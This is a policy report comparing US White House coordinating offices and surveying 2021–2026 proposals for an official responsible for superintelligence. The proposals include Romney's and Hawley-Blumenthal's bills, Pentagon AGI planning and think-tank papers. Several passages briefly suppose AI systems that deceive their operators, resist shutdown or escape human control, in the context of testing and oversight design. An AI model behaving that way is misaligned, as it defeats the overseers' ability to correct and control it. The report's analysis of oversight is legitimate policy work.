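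The new office's work also overlapped with that of two existing ones. The National Security Council staff receives the director's advice only "for their consideration", and the director has to prepare major response plans together with the national security adviser. Biden had a deputy national security adviser for cyber, Anne Neuberger, on that staff throughout his term. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, works with companies to protect their networks. The director is required by law to consult industry in support of CISA and in coordination with it, so the two could disagree about who speaks for the government. It is hard to judge from outside how much friction this has caused, but only the president can settle a disagreement between the director and either the council's staff or CISA.

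Funding was also a problem, because the law that created the office provided none, according to the encyclopedia article *United States National Cyber Director*. By August 2021 the White House had found $250,000 in contingency money to hire a few people for the first director, Chris Inglis, whom the Senate had confirmed in June. Congress provided $21 million later that year, and in December it let the office borrow staff from other agencies for up to three years each without paying for them.

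Inglis resigned in February 2023. Two acting directors ran the office until the Senate confirmed Harry Coker that December (GovCIO Media, *Senate Confirms New White House Cyber Director*). Trump nominated Sean Cairncross less than a month into his second term, but the Senate didn't confirm him until 2 August 2025. The office kept working during these gaps. It published its national cyber strategy in March 2023, weeks after Inglis left.

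### The pandemic office

The newest of the four posts, director of the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, is the easiest for a president to fill because the appointment doesn't need a Senate vote. Congress created the office in December 2022, nearly three years after COVID-19 reached the United States. Under the U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, the director belongs to the National Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council, and so can take part in meetings where the main decisions are made.

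The office's "primary function" is to give advice. The law also makes the director responsible for giving department heads "strategic direction" but provides no means of enforcing it. The director consults the Office of Management and Budget about preparedness but has no formal review of agencies' spending. Agencies are "authorized," but not obliged, to give the director the information the job requires. An office responsible for superintelligence would need a firmer rule, because it could not assess a dangerous model if the agency that had tested it withheld the results.

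Congress required the director to report to it every two years on biological threats and on gaps in the government's preparations. The director must also appoint an industry liaison within ten days of the start of a federal response to a dangerous outbreak. Within 20 days of the start of the response, the liaison must identify the affected industries and plan how to keep in touch with them.

Biden took almost seven months to open the office, although no Senate vote was required. He named Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force major general and combat surgeon, as its first director on 21 July 2023, according to the news report *White House launches Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*. Friedrichs had recently joined the National Security Council staff to work on the same subject. An archived White House page shows that he was still director at the end of Biden's term, with Nikki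 Romanik as his deputy.

It is uncertain how many people have worked there since Trump returned to office in January 2025. The law lets the director appoint up to 25 employees but sets no minimum, as with the National Security Council.

### Which features have lasted

The table gives the main figures for all four posts. These figures come from different years, so they are a better guide to each office's scale than to its current condition.

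| Post | Staff | Money | Gaps at the top | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug control director (1988) | 65 full-time in fiscal 2018 | $18.4 million operating budget in fiscal 2018 | No confirmed director from January 2017 to January 2019, or in August 2021 | Congressional Research Service, GAO, Sacco and Finklea |
| Coordinator against weapons of mass destruction (2007) | No known office staff | No amount in the law | Unfilled in June 2008; apparently never filled as designed | U.S. Code, Reif |
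| National Cyber Director (2021) | Up to 75 hires outside normal pay and hiring rules; no cap on the total | $250,000 at first, then $21 million in late 2021 | February to December 2023; January to August 2025 | U.S. Code, *United States National Cyber Director*, GovCIO Media |
| Pandemic office director (2022) | At most 25 employees; actual number since January 2025 uncertain | No amount in the law | December 2022 to July 2023; position since January 2025 uncertain | U.S. Code, *White House launches Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* |

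Annual funding seems to protect an office better than a permanent law does. The drug office survived for eight years after its authorisation expired because Congress kept funding it. The 2007 law never expired, but it doesn't seem to have produced a working office. A bill to create a superintelligence post should therefore include funding for its first year, which the cyber director's law lacked.

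Senate confirmation slows appointments. The drug office went two years without a confirmed director, and the cyber office has twice lacked one for more than six months. But confirmation also lets senators question the nominee and extract promises, and Biden was slow to open the pandemic office even though its head didn't need a Senate vote. A deputy who can take over without a vote seems a sensible compromise.

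Budget review has lasted longest of the stronger powers, and it changed at least one department's plans in 1997. It works best when the president shares the director's priorities, and it needs a published strategy to judge the budgets against. But Congress has not given the full power to any other post. The cyber director can only advise on budgets, and the pandemic director cannot review them. The departments and the Office of Management and Budget probably contributed to this, since both would lose some control to another reviewer.

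Four cases can't prove that any of these features makes the country safer. Almost 70,000 Americans died of drug overdoses in 2018, thirty years after Congress created the drug office, but nobody knows how many would have died without it. The two newest offices have existed for less than six years. Congress also chose different designs for different dangers, so the effect of a Senate vote or a budget power is hard to separate from the effect of the danger itself or the president.

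The comparison with superintelligence is weakest on power over companies. Reviewing budgets gives the drug director some influence because the government spends so much on drug control, about $40 billion in fiscal 2021. But private companies build most frontier models and largely decide what to spend on them. None of the four laws lets its official give orders to companies. The drug director may request data from companies, the cyber director consults them and the pandemic office appoints someone to stay in touch with them. A superintelligence official with all of these powers could challenge the Pentagon's AI budget, but couldn't make a developer delay a model or hand over its test results.

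## AI advisers in the White House, 2018 to mid-2026

The defence act that created the post of National Cyber Director on 1 January 2021 also created a White House office for AI. Congress placed the office inside the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), under a director who reports to the head of OSTP rather than to the president, and gave it no power over other agencies. Since then, presidents have mostly run AI policy through people they chose themselves. The investor David Sacks, who advised Donald Trump on AI and cryptocurrency for 14 months, came closest to being a national AI adviser.

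### The office Congress created

The White House set up a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to coordinate agencies' work. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which passed as part of the defence act, required such a committee by law and added an office to support it. OSTP opened the National AI Initiative Office within three weeks, before Trump's first term ended. The White House called it the "central hub" for federal AI research and policymaking.

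The office's legal duties are more modest. Under the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, the office's director supports two committees, acts as a point of contact on federal AI work, runs public outreach and helps agencies use research results. The interagency committee is responsible for most of the coordination. The head of OSTP co-chairs it with an official from the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation. The committee writes a strategic plan and proposes a joint AI budget to the Office of Management and Budget, but it can't reject an agency's budget request. The law also bars anyone working under the initiative from directing intelligence activities. That limit matters more now that the National Security Agency has a role in the secure release of frontier models.

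Congress passed the Act almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, and treated AI mainly as a research field that needed money and trained people. The Act lists safety as one research topic among others. The initiative expires on 1 January 2031.

The Act also created an outside panel, the National AI Advisory Committee, to advise the president and the new office. The committee has a firmer legal basis than the president's science council, which rests on executive orders, but in July 2026 no meetings were scheduled on *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, a web page run by NIST, the standards institute that supports the panel. The page still invited nominations, but readers had to send an email to find out who the current members were.

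Lynne Parker, the Initiative Office's founding director, returned to the White House in 2025 as executive director of Trump's science council and counselor to the head of OSTP, according to E&E News' *Trump signals AI focus for science advisory council*. Trump's AI order that year gave the Initiative Office no part in writing his action plan.

### Biden's council and his special adviser

Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a more senior body, the White House AI Council. The order names 28 members besides the chair, including most of the Cabinet, the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The council coordinated agencies and was supposed to ensure that they carried out AI policies on time, but it had no power to overrule them.

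The chair was Bruce Reed, the president's deputy chief of staff for policy. That choice made some sense, because a deputy chief of staff can chase a cabinet secretary about an overdue report more easily than a technical expert can. Biden also had a special adviser for AI, the Georgetown University academic Ben Buchanan. The order's list of members doesn't include that post, so Buchanan had no seat of his own on the body that coordinated AI.

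The council ended when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, he ordered agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any work done under the revoked order that conflicted with his own policy. Some of the work survived in altered form, including the AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

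### A post that no order created

In November 2024, Trump's transition team let it be known that he was considering an AI czar. GZERO Media's *Trump wants a White House AI czar* described an official who would coordinate the government's use of AI and its AI policy. On 5 December, Trump gave the job to David Sacks, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, and added cryptocurrency policy to the role. Sacks was to work on a legal framework that would give the crypto industry "the clarity it has been asking for", a phrase quoted in the Senate Banking Committee's *Letter to David Sacks*.

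Congress never voted on Sacks's post, and Trump's orders on AI and the science council, both dated 23 January 2025, treated it as already existing. The AI order gave Sacks part of the work on the action plan. The science council order, the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), made him co-chair of that outside council. Trump also put him in charge of a working group on digital assets that day. None of these roles let him give orders to a department or a company.

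The science council gave him some access to information. Agency heads must, as far as the law permits, give its co-chairs the scientific and technical information they request. The co-chairs can also ask for security clearances for members who need to advise on secret matters. But the order doesn't require AI companies to give the council any information.

### Two and a half days a week

Sacks was a special government employee, a status that limited him to 130 days of government work a year, or about two and a half days a week. A day counts if the employee is paid for it or does more than trivial work, according to the ethics guidance cited in a letter from Senator Warren's office (2025). The status let him keep his paid job at Craft Ventures. The Daily Beast's *Trump Exploits Rules to Keep Billionaire Crypto Bro in Admin* noted that he also avoided a Senate vote and full financial disclosure.

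Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress wrote to Sacks on 17 September 2025, the administration's 167th business day, asking for a list of every day he had worked. They calculated that someone working every business day would have reached the limit on days worked on 25 July, two days after the action plan came out. Craft Ventures had said that he split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House said it counted only the days he worked as czar. The total wasn't public, so outsiders couldn't tell whether he had exceeded the limit.

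His investments caused a bigger dispute. Officials must normally stay out of decisions that affect their own holdings, but the White House waived this rule for Sacks twice. The first waiver, dated 5 March 2025, covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", meaning policies that affect the whole industry rather than one company. According to The Lever's *Trump issues ethics waiver for his AI crypto czar*, Trump had fired the Senate-confirmed head of the Office of Government Ethics a month earlier. The second waiver covered AI. *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) dates it to June.

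Sacks sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. He and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (The Public's Radio). Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance. Sacks replied that he had given up investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars, at a real cost to himself, and that the ethics office had found no conflicts. He may well have lost money on the sales, but that doesn't settle whether his decisions could raise the value of the investments he kept.

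The waivers reflect a problem that any superintelligence post would face. People who understand frontier AI well enough to advise a president have often worked for AI companies or invested in them. A full-time job with ordinary ethics rules would exclude some of them, or at least require them to sell more investments than Sacks did.

### What Sacks shaped

While Sacks was czar, the administration loosened Biden-era limits on AI chip exports to China. Sacks argued for an executive order against state AI laws. Trump shelved it a few times before signing it in December 2025. The order instructs the Justice Department to challenge state laws that the administration considers onerous. By then, states had passed more than 100 AI laws, most of them on deepfakes or on what developers must disclose. In March 2026, the week before Sacks left, the White House released a proposed national framework for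 AI legislation, which he promised to keep promoting.

It is hard to say how much of this Sacks caused. OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for months for an order against state laws, and Trump had promised deregulation before he hired Sacks. OSTP led the work on the action plan, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). Still, much of what a president's adviser can do is keep raising a proposal, and Sacks kept bringing back the order on state laws until Trump signed it.

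Nearly all of this work was meant to speed up AI development. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, wants AI companies to stop pursuing superintelligence until people understand the risks better. He said he objected mainly to Sacks's judgement rather than his conflicts of interest, and asked, "Where's the risk mitigation?" Bannon was a political opponent of Sacks, but his question points to a weakness in the post. Without a written mandate, an AI czar can leave the dangers of superintelligence to others, and there may be no one else responsible for them.

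Sacks announced on 26 March 2026 that his time as a special government employee had ended, Bose reported for Reuters. He would remain co-chair of the president's science council, a seat he had held since January 2025 because it came with the post he was giving up. He told The Verge that the role was "intended to be advice to the president and to the White House" and wouldn't involve coordinating agencies. The council's other members included Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to The Daily Signal.

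### Krishnan leaves and Wiles takes over

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, stayed three months longer than Sacks. Trump had announced the appointment of Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, in December 2024. Krishnan worked on the national framework and helped broker early access deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. Those deals were probably the closest any of these advisers came to the work of a superintelligence adviser, because the government needs to see a model before it can prepare for it.

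On 6 June 2026 Krishnan announced, without giving a reason, that he would leave at the end of the month. Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reported that Trump had signed Order 14409, which provides for voluntary tests of frontier models, four days before the announcement. The administration was losing an adviser who had negotiated with frontier model developers just as it was taking on more work with their models.

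By then several people were running AI policy, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had imposed export controls on the AI company Anthropic, which led to its Fable and Mythos models being taken down. Sacks could not have done this as czar, since the legal power belonged to Lutnick's department. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, disagreed about the government's response to AI. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

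Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was best placed to settle such disputes, but accounts of her role differ. Axios reported in June that she had not typically been involved in AI policy day to day. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* later called her the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the past eight months and said she had coordinated the work of the departments and agencies. That article was written after Trump replaced her in November 2026, so the eight months would have begun around March, when Sacks left.

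The two accounts may be compatible. A chief of staff can decide which department handles a problem without following the details, and her role may also have grown over the summer. She was certainly involved by 17 April, when she met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to discuss Mythos, as CP24's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported. Bessent had warned her about the model's risks to the financial sector, and she helped reopen contact with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted.

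Wiles had more influence over departments than Sacks or Krishnan did, because a chief of staff speaks for the president every day. But she was a political strategist who also had to run the rest of the White House, and no law required her to work on AI or explain her decisions to Congress.

### Speed, and what remains afterwards

The table puts the five questions to each post, along with how long each one lasted.

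| Post | Time in place | Legal basis | Reporting line | Power over others | Access to information | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Initiative Office | Since January 2021 | Act of Congress | Head of OSTP | None | What agencies share | Head of OSTP; Congress can change the law or the funding |
| Biden's AI council | 15 months | Executive order | President | Coordination | Through its members | President |
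| Sacks | 14 months, part-time | President's choice | President | None | Scientific information from agencies, through the science council | President |
| Krishnan | About 18 months | President's choice | Through OSTP | None | No known right of his own | White House |
| Wiles, as AI coordinator | About 8 months | President's choice | President | None by law, but considerable in practice | What departments brought to her | President |

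Critics agree that personal posts move fast but argue that they leave nothing behind. Trump's AI adviser had formal duties within three days of Trump taking office. By comparison, the Senate did not confirm Michael Kratsios as head of OSTP until 25 March. The action plan came out 181 days after Trump ordered it, one day after the deadline.

But Sacks did leave policies behind, including the chip export changes and the order against state laws. A later president could reverse both quickly, as Trump did with Biden's order. Sacks didn't leave an office that a successor could take over. Almost six months after Sacks stepped down, Trump was still only promising to name a second AI czar, according to Reuters' *Trump says he will appoint a new AI adviser, without providing details* (2026). Creating an office by law isn't enough either, since the Initiative Office has outlasted all of these advisers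 without gaining much influence.

The best defence of a post like Sacks's is that the government needed to act quickly. Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, said America's rivals were studying Sacks's every move and that he had never seen Sacks "sharper or more necessary". Congress had last passed a law on White House AI coordination before ChatGPT existed, so waiting for it to act could have meant having no policy at all.

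That argument is stronger for 2025 than for 2026. In 2025 the administration mostly wanted to remove rules, which a few determined people can do quickly. Responding to Mythos required people who could test a dangerous model and agencies that had agreed in advance who would act. A president can fill a personal post in a day, but can also leave it empty during an emergency. When Wiles met Amodei, Sacks had been gone for three weeks and nobody had replaced him.

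## Proposals for an official or office responsible for superintelligence, 2021 to August 2026

Trump's AI advisers never had a written job description that covered the dangers of superintelligence. Since 2021 other people have drafted parts of one in bills, amendments, think-tank papers and a model executive order. None uses the title "superintelligence adviser". The closest title was "special adviser on AI", a post that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Trump to give Elon Musk in November 2024, according to Firstpost's *Appoint Musk as special adviser on AI for White House* (2024). Musk already owned an AI company. The more useful drafts start with the work to be done, and together they describe most of the job.

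### A technology council under the vice president

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), a temporary panel created by Congress, published a draft executive order for a president to sign in *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*. The order would create a Technology Competitiveness Council chaired by the vice president. Its members would include most of the senior Cabinet, the budget director and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A new Assistant to the President for Technology Competitiveness would lead the staff and could run the meetings if the vice president wished.

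The council's main duty would be to write a National Technology Strategy every year and oversee how agencies carried it out. The strategy would analyse technology trends, compare American industries with those of rivals, and recommend export controls and research spending. The council would also "synchronize budgets and strategies" in consultation with the budget director, a much weaker power than the drug control director's authority to reject a budget.

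The draft order never mentions artificial intelligence. It covers "critical and emerging technologies" and treats them as fields in which the United States must lead, so the council would have no duty to prepare for a technology that its makers couldn't control. The council also "shall not interfere with existing lines of authority". The commission was relying on the vice president's rank to make up for this, since cabinet secretaries can't ignore a vice president as easily as they can ignore an assistant, but that works only while the president listens to the vice president.

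The commission also proposed two separate dialogues with China. The State Department, working with OSTP, would lead a regular dialogue on science and technology. The other would cover AI in weapons, and would be kept separate so that wider disputes between the two countries did not disrupt talks about avoiding a war. According to the commission, China had resisted this second kind of dialogue for nearly a decade.

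### A Commerce official who could block a model

On 19 December 2024, about two weeks before the 118th Congress ended, Mitt Romney and four other senators from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have created a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Safety, with a background in national security, to run a new review office. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and could either do many kinds of tasks or produce output on subjects such as biology or hacking.

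Before releasing such a model, a developer would test it with an evaluation designed by the office and send the office the results. The under secretary could then spend up to 90 days reviewing them and could demand more material. If the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, the under secretary could forbid its release. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model could go to prison for up to ten years, and lesser violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day.

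The office would have been a regulator with real power, but only over the five risks named in the bill. The under secretary could not have required tests for anything else, so a model that deceived its operators or resisted being shut down could have passed, as long as it gave no dangerous help with weapons or hacking. The office would have studied "unforeseen challenges" every two years, but it could only have reported on them.

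The bill also defined deployment as giving people access to a model outside the developer's custody, so a company could have used a dangerous model on its own premises without any review. This is a large gap for superintelligence because companies use their best models to help build the next ones. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reported that, according to insiders, AI had written as much as half of the code at some frontier companies by February 2025.

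The bill would have authorised $50 million for the office and up to 50 hires outside the normal pay rules. Eight agencies would each have had to lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. Congress never passed the bill, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct. No later proposal up to August 2026 would have given a named official the same power to refuse a company permission to release a model.

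### Plans for a race with China

When the Trump administration asked the public for ideas for its AI action plan in early 2025, several groups wrote directly about superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund (CAIS AF), an advocacy group, based its advice on *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI.

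The advice had three parts. "Nonproliferation" meant keeping advanced AI chips away from rogue actors, for example by requiring chips to report their location. "Deterrence" meant closely watching foreign frontier projects and building cyber weapons that could credibly discourage rivals from pursuing dangerous projects. "Competitiveness" meant making more chips at home and admitting skilled immigrants. CAIS AF also wanted stronger reporting requirements for frontier developers and suggested that the AI Safety Institute might turn to enforcing export controls.

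None of this creates a new post, but the deterrence part implies one. Somebody would have to judge when a foreign AI project had become dangerous enough for the US to threaten it, and a mistake could start a conflict. A president would want that judgement from someone who understood both the intelligence reports and the technology.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, went much further in its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025). It asked for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, including those able to improve or copy themselves. It also wanted off-switches on all advanced AI and government visibility into superintelligent systems. It presented these measures as a way to protect the presidency from losing power to an uncontrolled AI, an argument well suited to Trump.

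Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, considered how the government might build superintelligence itself. They interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every frontier AI company. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed insiders, so outsiders can't easily check it. One researcher told the Harrises that the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs" and that companies discouraged staff from talking to officials.

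A national project already had some official support. In 2024 a congressional commission on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most of the mental work people do. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a president might be able to force companies into such a project under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government compel firms to accept defence contracts. The official responsible for superintelligence would then have to oversee its construction, and would need very different supervision from an adviser who monitors private companies.

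### The Energy Department as tester

On 29 September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can work autonomously for long stretches, matches or exceeds people across most tasks, and has the potential to change itself in ways that could circumvent human control. The second condition is less demanding than usual, since the AI only has to match people.

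The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme to test models above the same 10²⁶ threshold as Romney's bill. The programme would:

- run classified tests, including attacks by expert teams, to estimate how likely a model is to cause serious incidents;
- develop "containment protocols" and contingency plans;
- help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human control;
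- propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seems likely, "including potential nationalization".

Developers would have to take part and, if asked, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A company that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit, and could not release its model. These duties would apply whether or not a company planned a release, so the bill would close much of the gap in Romney's.

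But the department couldn't block a model because of what its testers found. Even if they concluded that a system was likely to escape control, the company could release it the next day, having met its duty to take part. Hawley's testers could look for almost any danger but only report it, whereas Romney's under secretary could block a model over a narrow set of dangers.

The testers would also need a stricter definition of loss of control than the bill's. The bill includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which would cover a chatbot that ignored a request for a shorter answer.

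Hawley and Blumenthal's bill names no new official, in effect putting off that decision until a year of evidence has been gathered. The Secretary of Energy would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could recommend licensing, a new office or a new agency. The secretary would update the plan every year until the programme expired after seven years.

### The Pentagon's committee, and a House plan to give it more to do

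In December 2025 Congress used the annual defence act to deal with advanced AI, as it had for the National Cyber Director. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that this act is one of the few bills Congress has to pass every year. The fiscal 2026 version contained nearly two dozen AI provisions.

Section 1535 of the FY2026 NDAA required the Secretary of Defense to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes its members as "top brass". Lawfare lists their tasks as forecasting AI development, assessing adversaries' progress, analysing threats, writing policies to reduce the risks and planning for systems such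 as AGI. An earlier version of the bill defined AGI, but the final law doesn't.

By August 2026, this was the only one of these congressional proposals that had become law. It may have been the easiest to accept because it imposes no requirements on companies or other departments. The group's senior officers and officials meet four times a year, so they will depend heavily on whoever prepares their papers.

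In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed a much fuller role in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), meant for the next defence act. The amendment would put the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer in charge of an "AGI Preparedness Initiative". The officer would define levels of AGI by what a system could do, including strategic deception and research that produces more powerful AI. The officer would run war games, plan responses to the crises those games revealed, and look for gaps in the Pentagon's legal powers.

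A separate unit would monitor China's progress, keep a classified database of its military AI programmes and key people, and report at least once a year. Other duties include developing strategies to protect model weights from foreign governments and assessing whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself in a secure project.

Harrigan's amendment is unusually specific about staff. At least half of the technical team would need graduate-level education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. The team would also spend periods of at least 90 days at AI companies to keep their knowledge current, which would be harder for them than it was for staff in any of the older coordinating posts. The placements would help, though some staff would probably be tempted to stay with the companies.

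The officer would send policy recommendations to the Secretary of Defense, the president and Congress. That makes this the fullest description of a superintelligence adviser in any of the proposals, but the adviser would work in a single department and have no new power to make companies hand anything over.

### Two think tanks and one small office

The Center for a New American Security published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, in November 2025. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, published *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, in March 2026. Both papers propose building up CAISI, the Commerce Department's small testing centre, and neither proposes a new czar. Their agreement isn't entirely independent, since Salvador commented on a draft of the earlier paper.

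Egan and colleagues propose making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and raising its annual funding from between $10 million and $20 million in fiscal 2025 to $59.2 million. OSTP and the National Security Council would jointly run a working group on AI and national security. The group would report to Congress every quarter and keep "playbooks" for different dangers, each listing the available legal powers and the decision-makers to alert. After an incident, officials would review what went wrong.

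They argue for planning ahead mainly because AI is advancing faster than the government can make policy. During the 180 days that the administration spent on its AI action plan, the length of the software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled. A new federal regulation typically takes two or three years. But plans also become outdated, and Egan and colleagues point out that the government went eight years without substantively revising its national plan for cyber incidents.

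Salvador and colleagues put more weight on forecasting. They argue that a few analysts could have predicted, years in advance, the power shortages now slowing AI: "Straight lines on graphs could have told us the future." Such trends are easier to identify in hindsight, but a few analysts cost very little compared with the damage a missed trend can do. They propose turning CAISI into a "frontier analysis unit" that receives voluntary, confidential reports from companies. Every quarter it would brief the national security adviser, the Director of National Intelligence, cabinet secretaries and congressional leaders, with a secret annex.

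They would give CAISI between $50 million and $100 million a year and establish it in law, partly because they fear a later administration would redirect it to diversity programmes. They also want Congress to authorise the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats, which Marco Rubio created in 2025.

Recruitment is a problem for either design. Federal pay for most technical staff stops at about $195,000, and Salvador and colleagues put the median pay of software engineers in the industry above $500,000. One of their remedies is a reserve of private-sector experts who would work part-time as special government employees, as David Sacks did. The reservists would bring similar conflicts of interest unless someone kept them out of decisions about their employers.

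*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is mainly about a treaty, but it also lists steps that the United States could take at home. One is to put AI strategy under a single organisation led by the White House. Another is to have a separate team identify milestones in AI development and prepare a response before anyone reaches them. This would be a useful addition to forecasting, because officials would decide what a warning meant before it arrived.

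### Blackburn's draft and the employees' letter

In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It included the Energy Department testing programme from the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). It also had a ban on companion chatbots for children and a measure that would let users and the government sue over harm from AI systems as they can over other products. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, from her office, lists further provisions on layoffs and data centres' electricity use.

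On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems build better ones. The government would need someone to negotiate with other countries and someone to judge whether the tools worked.

### The job the drafts describe

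The table sorts the duties in these texts into seven tasks. Blackburn's draft has the same testing programme as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, so it has no separate entry.

| Duty | Proposals that include it | What the official would need |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | NSCAI; Hawley-Blumenthal bill; Pentagon committee; Harrigan amendment; Salvador and colleagues | Early knowledge of what companies are training, and staff who understand it |
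| Testing | Romney bill; Hawley-Blumenthal bill; Egan and colleagues | A law that makes companies hand over models, or their continuing consent |
| Incident response | Hawley-Blumenthal bill (plans only); Egan and colleagues; Harrigan amendment | Agreement in advance on who acts, and emergency powers |
| Lab security | Romney bill; Harris and Harris; Harrigan amendment (strategies only) | Binding standards and a right to inspect |
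| Watching rivals | NSCAI; CAIS AF; Pentagon committee; Harrigan amendment; Salvador and colleagues | Secret intelligence, and a say in what the agencies collect |
| International talks | NSCAI; Egan and colleagues; *Pacing the Frontier* | The president's backing and the State Department's cooperation |
| Slowing or stopping | Romney bill (release only); Hawley-Blumenthal bill (options for Congress); Future of Life Institute; *Pacing the Frontier* | Access to the president to advise it; a law to order it |

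Under existing law, an adviser with security clearances and the president's confidence could forecast, watch rivals and take part in talks. Testing and lab security are harder, because a company can refuse to cooperate. No draft combines a wide range of duties with strong powers over companies. Romney's under secretary would have had the strongest powers over companies, but would have worked below a cabinet secretary who could overrule the under secretary's decisions. Harrigan's officer would have the widest range of duties but hardly any power outside the Pentagon.

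Incident response depends on emergency laws that are poorly suited to AI. Egan and colleagues note that the emergency law presidents use most often, which covers international transactions, applies only to threats that come wholly or largely from abroad. It would be of little use against an accident at an American company. The cybersecurity agency CISA can issue emergency directives within hours, but only to civilian federal agencies. The main powers in the Defense Production Act had lapsed when Egan and colleagues wrote.

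The duty to advise on slowing or stopping AI development is the least worked out. Romney's bill provides for judging one model at a time, so it could not address a danger from the pace of the whole industry. A moratorium like the Future of Life Institute's could, but somebody would have to decide which systems might escape human control, and companies would dispute nearly every decision.

### Adviser or regulator

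*Review* (2025), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, objected that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill amounts to regulation under another name. The bill doesn't let the Energy Department regulate developers, but it requires them to provide information and fines them if they don't. The post predicted that the bill's programme "would be certain to morph into an active regulatory effort".

The bill has some protection against that, because the programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it, and the department can't change which models it covers until Congress passes a resolution. Still, the blog is probably right about the direction, because the bill orders the department to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which people who want a regulator will see as the bill's main attraction.

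A broader objection is that compulsory rules would slow American companies down. Egan and colleagues share some of that worry and would begin with voluntary cooperation. But they expect companies to share less as the disadvantages of openness grow, so they want OSTP to draft compulsory rules now and hold them in reserve. The government would impose the rules if it found evidence that companies were hiding something, but it might never see that evidence if it relied on those companies for information. Egan and colleagues therefore also want Congress to protect employees of AI companies who report dangers. A bill that would do so had been in committee since May 2025.

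Nationalisation drew the sharpest criticism. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) listed the study of nationalisation among the provisions that would badly damage American technological leadership. In *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, a supporter argued that the Energy Department must be able to test the most advanced systems because recent breakthroughs may have opened a path to superintelligence.

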